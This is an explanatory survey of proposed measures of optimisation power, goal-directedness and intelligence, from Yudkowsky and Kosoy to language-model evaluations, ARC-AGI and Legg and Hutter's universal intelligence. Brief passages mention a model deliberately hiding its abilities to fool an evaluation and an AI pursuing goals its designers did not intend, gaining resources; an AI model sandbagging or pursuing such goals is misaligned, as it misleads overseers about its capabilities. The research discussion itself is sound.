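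The proposal measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode events drawn from the default distribution using a code designed for the new one. For the certain 3, the least disturbing way to reach an expected utility of 3 is to move half of the worst outcome's probability to the best, which gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The divergence from the default is 0.14 bits, which is the certain 3's score. The gamble scores −0.02 bits, so the two actions are in the right order.

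Garrabrant's measure meets the first five requirements but not the one about random choices, so a gamble's score is no longer the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. Securing the 4 for certain gets an infinite score, because this divergence is infinite whenever the new distribution rules out something that the default allowed. Averaging would make the even gamble between the 0 and the 4 infinite as well, but the measure gives it −0.02. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would give the certain 4 a more sensible 1.58 bits. The loss of averaging matters to anyone who wanted a theory of optimisation to have, as information theory does, one quantity for single events and another for their average.

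Altair's response is to measure only how far the world has moved up an ordering, without using utilities. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he gives two examples of optimisation that works without measuring how much better one result is than another. In natural selection, mutations arise at random and some of the mutants die. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in whichever direction reduces its error.

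On this view, the example of the certain 3 and the gamble isn't a problem, because the measure was never meant to compare gambles. This is consistent, but it rules out much of what people wanted to use the measure for. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that most interesting environments are unpredictable in practice, so anyone comparing agents in them will need numerical values. Even without chance, an ordering of states doesn't determine when to compare them. One agent may have the best state after ten steps and another after a hundred. Altair answers that only the later state matters, because anything valuable about the earlier ones, such as someone's memory of them, would still show up in it, but the observer still has to decide when to stop.

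### When nobody has stated the goal

All these measures begin with the agent's preferences, which are hard to infer from behaviour because any behaviour is optimal for some goal. Suppose a man walks into a lamp post. If his utility function assigns 1 to doing exactly what he did and 0 to everything else, he has succeeded completely. An observer could also adjust his beliefs instead of his goals, and suppose that he wants to reach the shops but is convinced that every path around the lamp post leads to eternal torture.

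Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have used constructions like these to argue that nobody can infer an agent's utility function from behaviour alone. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, disagrees. She accepts that the contrived goals exist, but penalises them for their complexity. The man's goal, like the one invented for a random sequence of coin tosses, is as complicated as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A goal is a good explanation when it is much simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve it.

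Her definition assigns a policy π a *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies:

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Here C is a measure of complexity in bits. The penalty for the agent's prior, D(ζ₀‖ζ), is its divergence from a standard prior, ζ₀, which favours simple environments. Suppose the goal has a complexity of 50 bits, the penalty for the prior is 30 bits, and the simplest policy that does as well as the agent's has a complexity of 1,000 bits. The agent's policy then has a goal-directed intelligence of 1,000 − 50 − 30 = 920 bits. For the man and the lamp post, the goal is about as complex as the policy, so nothing remains after the subtraction. An observer can make the same calculation for any candidate goal and choose the one that gives the highest result.

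Program length alone would be a poor measure of complexity. A program that plays perfect chess can be very short, because it only has to try every continuation to the end of the game, although it would never finish in practice. If C counted only length, perfect chess would have low complexity and a perfect player would score very little. Kosoy therefore also counts the time and memory a policy uses when it runs and the time and memory used to prepare it, which for a neural network means training. She takes logarithms of the times, so that searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing the right n bits into the program.

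The definition is closely related to Yudkowsky's measure. The two can be connected by fixing the goal and the prior, treating the agent's *policy* as the outcome, and replacing the default distribution with one that gives a policy of complexity C a probability proportional to 2 to the power of −C. The policy's optimisation power is then the improbability, in bits, of drawing a policy that does at least as well, which is roughly the complexity of the simplest such policy. Subtracting the complexity of the goal and the prior gives g. The baseline is therefore a randomly written program instead of a world without the agent, so there is no need to imagine that world.

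Kosoy's definition uses the agent's own prior to calculate expected utility, so an agent with a simple but false picture of the world can score highly. Only the highest score is unattainable. A policy is "perfectly" goal-directed when no finite machine can match its expected utility, and in the version without a time penalty, no computer program can have such a policy.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, Kosoy gave a similar measure that counts only program length. A reader objected that it might give low scores to some very capable agents. A general search procedure takes a fixed number of bits to write down, and a short added instruction can make it search for an extremely long time. A very capable agent's program might therefore be barely longer than the description of its goal. Kosoy replied that she already knew about the problem and regarded this version as a toy model,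 to be replaced by one that also counts computation.

Kosoy also conjectured that a perfectly optimal policy would determine its utility function almost completely. Another reader asked about a program that plays Go, whose winning strategy stays the same if a strange position that never arises is worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated. Setting any utility function to zero after an action the agent never takes leaves the agent's behaviour optimal, so behaviour reveals little about what an agent would want in situations it avoids. She still hopes to find a version of the conjecture that holds.

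### Predicting choices from a goal

MacDermott later worked with Fox and other colleagues on a measure that researchers can calculate for small systems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing blindly.

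In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To test whether it wants cheese, an observer considers every success rate a mouse could have and works out the most random behaviour that achieves each one, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. The prediction that fits best is an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. Predictive accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does. The best prediction scores −0.50 and a blind guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19 (0.28 bits). A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69 (1 bit).

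Changing the zero or unit of the utility function makes no difference, because the observer considers every success rate. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and so does any agent whose choices cannot affect the goal. The agent doesn't need to know where everything is, because the calculation compares its behaviour only with policies that use the same observations. A mouse that can smell which way to go but can't see the cheese can still get the maximum score.

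The score measures how strongly behaviour points to a goal, which is different from skill. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always missing the cheese is no more likely to happen by accident than always finding it. The paper notes that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that takes the only correct turn at each of a hundred two-way junctions scores 100 bits, even if the turns are easy to find, because each one adds to the evidence that the mouse has a goal.

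MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. The researchers first replaced between 10% and 90% of a good policy's moves with random ones, and the score fell towards zero as randomness increased. They then kept the policies optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. The score for the stated goal fell again, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal.

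When the researchers searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better than the official goal did. An observer who infers goals this way may therefore find a goal more specific than the one the designers gave the agent. The designers would have accepted any of the goal squares, but these runs don't show whether the agent would have.

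A version of the lamp-post problem also affects this measure. If the goal may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Kosoy would exclude such goals by penalising complexity. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the observer choose which facts the goal may refer to, such as the agent's position but not its moves. The score can be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out what the agent cares about.

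Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a maze with no cheese, where a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random look the same. This objection is weak, because zero is the correct score when there is no evidence. Their questions about what exactly the mouse wants are harder to answer. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein, or just to stop being hungry. They also imagine two mice that can see each other's moves. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard take a score to show only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of this,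 since they describe their score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive mathematical bounds on what an observer can predict about an agent in new situations from its past behaviour alone. They assume that the agent's behaviour follows from an internal model of the world. More observation of the same kind can't overcome these bounds, because two agents may behave identically in familiar situations but have different beliefs about unfamiliar ones.

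### Goal-directedness in language models

A less capable agent gets a lower maximum entropy score even if it is trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from ability. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as:

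GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

Suppose an agent has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, the agent could manage 17 cm if it used all its abilities, and it actually builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.75. The score is relative to what the same agent could achieve at full effort, rather than what a perfect agent or a human could achieve, so an agent with poor abilities can still score 1.

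It is difficult to find out what a model would achieve with full effort. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, and divided each task into parts that they could test separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. The researchers tested height estimation separately to see how accurately the model could measure, then used its errors to simulate 10,000 attempts at the task and calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build.

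In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, which requires comparing many arrangements. In some versions, the program also changed 20% of the model's actions at random and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia 20% of the time. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each.

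Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poorly matched towers without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task but no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement, so its score was lower.

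The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests the measure captures something about the models themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its measured abilities should have allowed. Conversation length didn't explain the shortfall either. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the parts one after another in a single conversation than when the models had to organise the whole task themselves.

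This relies on the models making a proper effort in the separate tests. If a model puts equally little effort into those tests and the main task, its estimated ability will be too low and it will look fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less persistence, which is plausible for models that cut corners but wouldn't hold for one deliberately hiding its abilities. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short may have stopped measuring because it was pursuing brevity instead.

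Later research has examined the internals of the models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way through grids with walls. The model could see the whole grid, so it had all the facts it needed but still had to work out a route. It chose a best move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

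Irrelevant objects did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. Someone using a purely behavioural measure might conclude that the model wanted keys.

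The team then trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps had about three-quarters of the squares correct before the model began reasoning. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from mistaken beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these moves must have been correct by chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open grid. The share of mistakes that were correct on the reconstructed map was 88% on grids with few walls but only 37% in mazes, where usually only one direction is right. Altering the activity in single layers didn't change the model's moves, so the researchers haven't yet shown that the model uses this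 picture to choose them.

Other tests grade several qualities separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. A system that merely reacts gets a 0 for purpose. Higher grades depend on whether a system's goal remains stable when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The grades are meant as thresholds for managing risk, so they don't need the kind of common unit the theorists were looking for.

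### Scoring goals that are useful for almost any end

A 2025 proposal tries to define intelligence without identifying the agent's final goal. It defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it *tends to* achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, which are goals that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue. Testing every agent against one fixed goal would be unfair, since a machine that fills the world with paperclips isn't stupid for making few staples. But a paperclip maker and a staple maker would both need energy, and both might end up harnessing the power of stars. The phrase "tends to" allows for bad luck, since an agent with a good strategy would succeed in most of the situations it might have faced.

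An observer can apply this definition without knowing what the agent wants, which is useful when assessing an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended. For example, a system that deliberately gives wrong answers would seem unintelligent if judged by how many it gets right, but might not if judged by how well it gains resources.

One critic objected that this is a way to measure intelligence in some settings, not a definition of it. Acquiring resources makes sense only when there will be later moves to use them in. Someone answering a single mathematics question has no use for more energy or money, but can still answer well or badly. The proposer replied that inventing new technology and most other things that make AI important take many moves, and accepted that the definition might not cover the rest. This seems a fair reply for someone concerned with AI risk, but it means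 giving up on a general definition.

The definition also favours some goals over others, as its author acknowledges. A very impatient agent has little reason to build up resources, and an agent that wants to die as soon as possible has almost none, so both will score low however cleverly they pursue their goals. Another commenter pointed out that two weaker agents may control the same number of features of the world but different ones, and that only very capable agents control so much that their achievements overlap. The score would then be least reliable for comparing agents of modest ability.

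Some goals may even raise the score by accident. The author imagines agents that never stop believing in Newton's physics, but happen to want arrangements of matter that are in fact working quantum computers. They would build very useful machines and count as more intelligent than other agents with the same beliefs about physics, while remaining wrong about how the machines work.

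## Counting resources and the range of tasks

If intelligence is measured by optimisation power alone, a foolish king can rank above a brilliant peasant, and a machine that can only play chess can rank above nearly everyone who plays it. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", also requires an agent to get its results without using too many resources, and to do so in many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones. MIRI adopted this as its working definition in 2013 and summarised the efficiency condition as optimisation power divided by resources used.

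"Efficient" here refers to *resource efficiency*, how much an agent achieves for the time, computation and materials it uses. Relative efficiency instead concerns whether an observer could predict an agent's errors or improve on its plans.

### Evolution and the gift of money

Natural selection has a great deal of optimisation power. It produced bees and beavers, and it works in every domain that affects survival and reproduction. But it can test a mutation only through the lives and deaths of the organisms that carry it. Yudkowsky quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution could not in a billion years. The student reasons about whole classes of possibilities at once and discards most of them untested, rather than imagining quadrillions of experiments.

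In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky imagines giving human engineers 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and expects their products would be overwhelmingly better than anything in biology. A rough calculation shows how inefficient natural selection is when experiments are counted as a resource. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits. Even if selection had determined every letter, that would be six billion bits, or less than 10⁻³⁴ bits per experiment.

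Yudkowsky argues that natural selection need not be intelligent to have made intelligent people, because a maker can lack the abilities of its product. For example, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves.

Money raises the same issue on a smaller scale. A woman who inherits a million pounds can get many things she couldn't get the day before, so her optimisation power has gone up, but she is no cleverer. If the money counts as a resource, she has to achieve more with it to keep the same score. Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint about programmers who boast about how many lines of code they have produced, when they should regard the lines as spent.

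Some readers thought the extra condition was unnecessary because an agent that cares about saving fuel already ranks wasteful outcomes low in its preference ordering, and its optimisation power reflects this. Another reader pointed out that something is a resource only if using it for one goal leaves less for another, so it makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goal, which competes with no other goal. Both objections are right from the agent's point of view. But an observer may want to know what the agent would do with a hundred times as many computers, which requires separating the agent's resources from how well it uses them.

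### Bees, beavers and tigers

A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Deep Blue, like the bee, was limited to one task. It examined hundreds of millions of moves per second, but only on a chessboard. If Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. That would have taken very little optimisation, perhaps a single bit, but Deep Blue couldn't have predicted or prevented it.

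Yudkowsky uses the same idea against the saying that a tiger can eat you however smart you are. The saying is true of someone thrown naked into a pit with no time to prepare. A tiger is a better optimiser than a falling asteroid, which doesn't correct its course when people nudge it aside. The tiger chases prey that runs and waits under the tree if the prey climbs one. But it can't counter a person who comes back with a tank or poisoned meat, because both are outside the domain in which it can learn and plan.

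A definition of intelligence cannot require success in every domain, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out an agent that optimises well in all possible universes. Yudkowsky describes the human domain as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", meaning orderly places where fairly simple causes have regular effects. Even within this domain, people are much better at throwing spears than at writing programs.

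His definition doesn't explain how to weigh one domain against another. MIRI suggests fixing a standard distribution of goals and environments, weighted towards the ones people care about, with a penalty for using resources. Skill at science would then count for more than skill at abstract painting, and success in the solar system for more than success inside a black hole. The resulting number would partly reflect the interests of whoever chose the weights.

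### Hanson's production function

Robin Hanson had already objected that wealth also lets people reach unlikely goals. He thought dividing by resources made little sense and recommended using a *production function*, as economists do, which gives a system's output on a particular task as a function of its inputs and features.

A bakery's output, for example, depends on its flour, ovens and bakers. A second baker may almost double the number of loaves, while a tenth may only get in the way if there is one oven. Loaves per baker is therefore a poor guide to how well someone runs the bakery. An economist would ask how many more loaves one extra baker would add with everything else unchanged, which is a partial derivative of the production function. Similarly, to compare the king with the peasant, one would work out what each could achieve with ten, a hundred and a thousand soldiers.

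Yudkowsky conceded that his division was crude. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion arithmetic operations, and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably the better design. A comparison with blind search supports his view. A search that tests one random option per operation would need about 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion, operations to find a 40-bit result, so the first mind is barely better than guesswork. An 80-bit result would take the blind search about a trillion times longer, but the second mind needs only twice as many operations as the first.

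He concluded that "divide by resources" was really a reminder to pay attention to resources, and that he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. One mind ranks above another if it achieves at least as much with no more of any resource, and does better in at least one respect. A third mind that achieved 80 bits with one trillion operations would rank above the other two. Those two remain unranked relative to each other, because nobody has seen what either would do with the other's resources. One reader wondered whether a human with ten times as much memory would think better or just be overwhelmed, and suggested treating the ability to use extra resources as a separate dimension of intelligence.

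Yudkowsky did not think production functions solved the problem either. A partial derivative is still a division, and a division needs interchangeable units. Computer time comes in such units, but information mostly doesn't, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, it isn't clear how much of anything they have used. Economists avoid this problem by converting everything to market prices, but somebody has to set the prices, and as Yudkowsky put it, "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". Prices also can't be used to measure how intelligent a whole economy is, since a more capable one might value the same resources quite differently.

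Looking inside an agent doesn't reliably show how much its different resources are worth. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a well-designed AI would balance its resources, so that moving a little computing power from one task to another would never raise its expected utility. But suppose a mind would trade two units of processing for one of memory. Memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be bad at using its processors. An observer can't tell which without already knowing that the mind is well balanced.

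These objections are serious for anyone who wants to compare arbitrary agents with unknown goals. They matter much less when the task is fixed and everyone agrees on which resource to count, as is the case for most researchers who measure AI systems today. Some of them publish partial orderings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) plots a *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, so it ranks higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, but the ordering doesn't rank it above cheaper models with lower scores.

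The choice of resource also changes the frontier. When Artificial Analysis counted cost per task, OpenAI shared the frontier with Anthropic and Meta. When it counted the amount of text generated per task, all the models on the frontier were OpenAI's except Fable 5.2.

### Ten million easy bits

A reader called Toby asked Yudkowsky to consider two tasks, each requiring an output of ten million bits (zeros and ones). In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success has a probability of 2 in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ and is worth 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky called this the "alternating-bits problem" in his reply, but the score is the same for alternating bits, because exactly two sequences alternate throughout.

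In the second task, the bits have to make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more sequences qualify, so the score is lower; if there were a million times as many, it would be about 20 bits lower. Yet the second task seems to require real intelligence, while a few lines of code are enough for the first.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial only to a mind that sees the pattern immediately. A mind that couldn't see it might struggle with each bit in turn, yet find singing easy. If all it could do was submit random sequences to a sealed box that answered yes or no, the first task really would be harder, since fewer sequences pass. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty lies in finding the method, so he would measure it by how hard it is to find a program that searches the space well.

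Another reader correctly answered that a yes-or-no box makes it a different problem, and that the first task becomes easy again if the box reports how close each attempt came. Suppose the box reports how many neighbouring pairs differ. Flipping every bit up to a given point changes only whether the pair at that point differs, so a mind can work along the sequence and repair one pair at a time. It needs at most 9,999,999 attempts, whereas random guessing with a yes-or-no answer would take an average of 2⁹'⁹⁹⁹'⁹⁹⁹. The optimisation power is the same in both cases.

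Dividing by resources makes Toby's problem worse. A program that prints ten million zeros in about ten million operations achieves roughly one bit per operation, 25 billion times the score of the mind that needed a trillion operations for 40 bits. The program looks unintelligent only if we consider that it can do nothing else, or that somebody else found the method. Requiring success in many domains deals with the first point. For the second, Yudkowsky had briefly suggested measuring how much earlier thought it would take to get the same result with the same resources or fewer.

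### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, included that earlier work in his definition. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its experience and its built-in knowledge. Roughly, a system gets credit for each task according to the skill it reaches and how far the task goes beyond what it was prepared for. That credit is then divided by the system's built-in knowledge and its experience of the task. The program that prints zeros gets no credit, because its programmer supplied the entire solution. A chess program may be superb at chess and still score poorly because it has played millions of games against itself.

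Chollet and Yudkowsky therefore count different resources. Chollet's formula doesn't include computation, so an agent that learns a game from one example after a year of calculation scores the same as an agent that learns it from the same example in a second. Yudkowsky would rate the first agent lower because it used more computation.

Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to apply his definition. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now plots each system's score against its cost per task, because the organisation regards using minimal resources as part of intelligence. The organisation says competition entries run on a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Entries can now score highly within such limits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked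 ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people need when they first play it. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline. This is close to Chollet's idea, since every wasted action is experience that a better learner would not have needed.

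The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to its task, and 99.9% with another harness called a Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

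| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

More reasoning made the whole test cheaper. The model solved the games in fewer actions when it thought harder about each action, so it needed fewer calls and generated less text overall. With the standard harness, maximum effort scored higher and cost less than medium effort, so even a partial ordering ranks it above medium. With the Provider Adapter, high effort scored slightly better than maximum effort but cost slightly more, so a partial ordering leaves those two unranked.

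The gap between the harnesses is harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software. Zeng and colleagues' own harness had an even larger effect. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without this harness and 95.35% with it, although the researchers reran the weaker games at a higher setting and kept the better scores.

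It seems more accurate to credit the score to the model and harness together, just as the king's score belongs to the king with his army. In Chollet's terms, though, a harness that tells a model to work like a physicist contains built-in knowledge, and so does a model that has learned from an enormous amount of text. Neither the number of actions nor the price per task measures how much of this knowledge the system has.

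ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition compares a system with human learners rather than with a perfect learner. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is impressive even if a better player could have finished in half as many.

### Holding the achievement fixed

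One way to avoid dividing bits by dollars is to fix the achievement and compare only its cost. Roodman and Bye (2026) took this approach in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

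A price reflects more than resource efficiency, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about market prices. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a score fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A reader added that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be covering part of the cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated a five- to tenfold annual fall, and attributed it to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms.

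The results also depend on what one holds fixed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, prices fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026, far slower than 13-fold. The price per *completed task* stopped falling, because the amount of text that reasoning models generated grew faster than the price of text fell. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach an old score, while Zhu followed the market as a whole, so both can be right. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of price decline changed a great deal. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion that an ordering is easier to defend than a number.

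*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures resources in hours on a computer chip rather than in money. It tests how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. This separates judgement about experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt may use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task is the baseline.

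An attempt's score plotted against the hours it has used is in effect a production function with one input. If the expert finishes the 40 hours with a certain score and the model reached that score after 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the time when the expert passed the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts could match its final result with about 7% of its computation. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

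The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When the same attempts are compared by final score instead of hours, the doubling time is a steady 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both figures are correct. Improvements come slowly late in an attempt, and a slightly better score can take many more hours of computation, so a modest lead in results becomes a large lead in resource efficiency. How fast progress appears therefore depends on which measure is reported.

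The multiplier leaves out the computation a model uses to think. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, its estimated multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost rose by 53%. The gain is uncertain because the confidence interval is consistent with no improvement. Including the cost of thinking wouldn't favour the experts, since an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 and an average human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. A more important limitation is that the tasks give quick and reliable feedback, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

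Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models could predict the results of 1,173 experiments, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Guessing that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608 on their scale. Random variation between runs keeps the average error from falling below about 0.211. The best models' error is roughly halfway between these two figures.

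An omniscient researcher would know the best recipe before the first experiment and would use the chip only to train the final model. A logically omniscient agent would need no computation to reason, so dividing its achievements by the computation it used to think would mean dividing by zero. Such agents might still differ in how much steel or electricity they needed to carry out their plans. But counting calculations and experiments against an agent makes sense only if it cannot calculate or test everything, so a definition that does this assumes an agent with limited knowledge.

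## Universal intelligence and the ideal agent AIXI

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the amount of computation an agent needs out of their definition. They argue that if limits on computing are a basic feature of the world, a definition doesn't need to mention them, and that if someone found a way round them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, people wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

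Their measure, *universal intelligence*, adds up an agent's performance in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described a few years earlier. Of all definitions of intelligence, this one seems the most likely to presuppose an all-knowing agent, because AIXI has unlimited computing power.

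### The formula, term by term

At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. A player who keeps seeing two heads should suspect that the coins are biased and change the guess.

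The reward has the same purpose as the food experimenters use to show a rat what they want. The agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, but each environment has its own rules for earning it, so the same set-up can represent a chess game, a puzzle or a job.

The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in environment μ. Which agent has the higher total can depend on how long rewards are counted. Suppose one agent soon earns 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 per round and then earns 1. After 100 rounds the explorer has only 36 points to the other's 90, but after 1,000 rounds it is ahead. To avoid choosing a rate at which later rewards are discounted, Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the way each environment distributes its rewards over time determines how much an agent gains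 by being patient.

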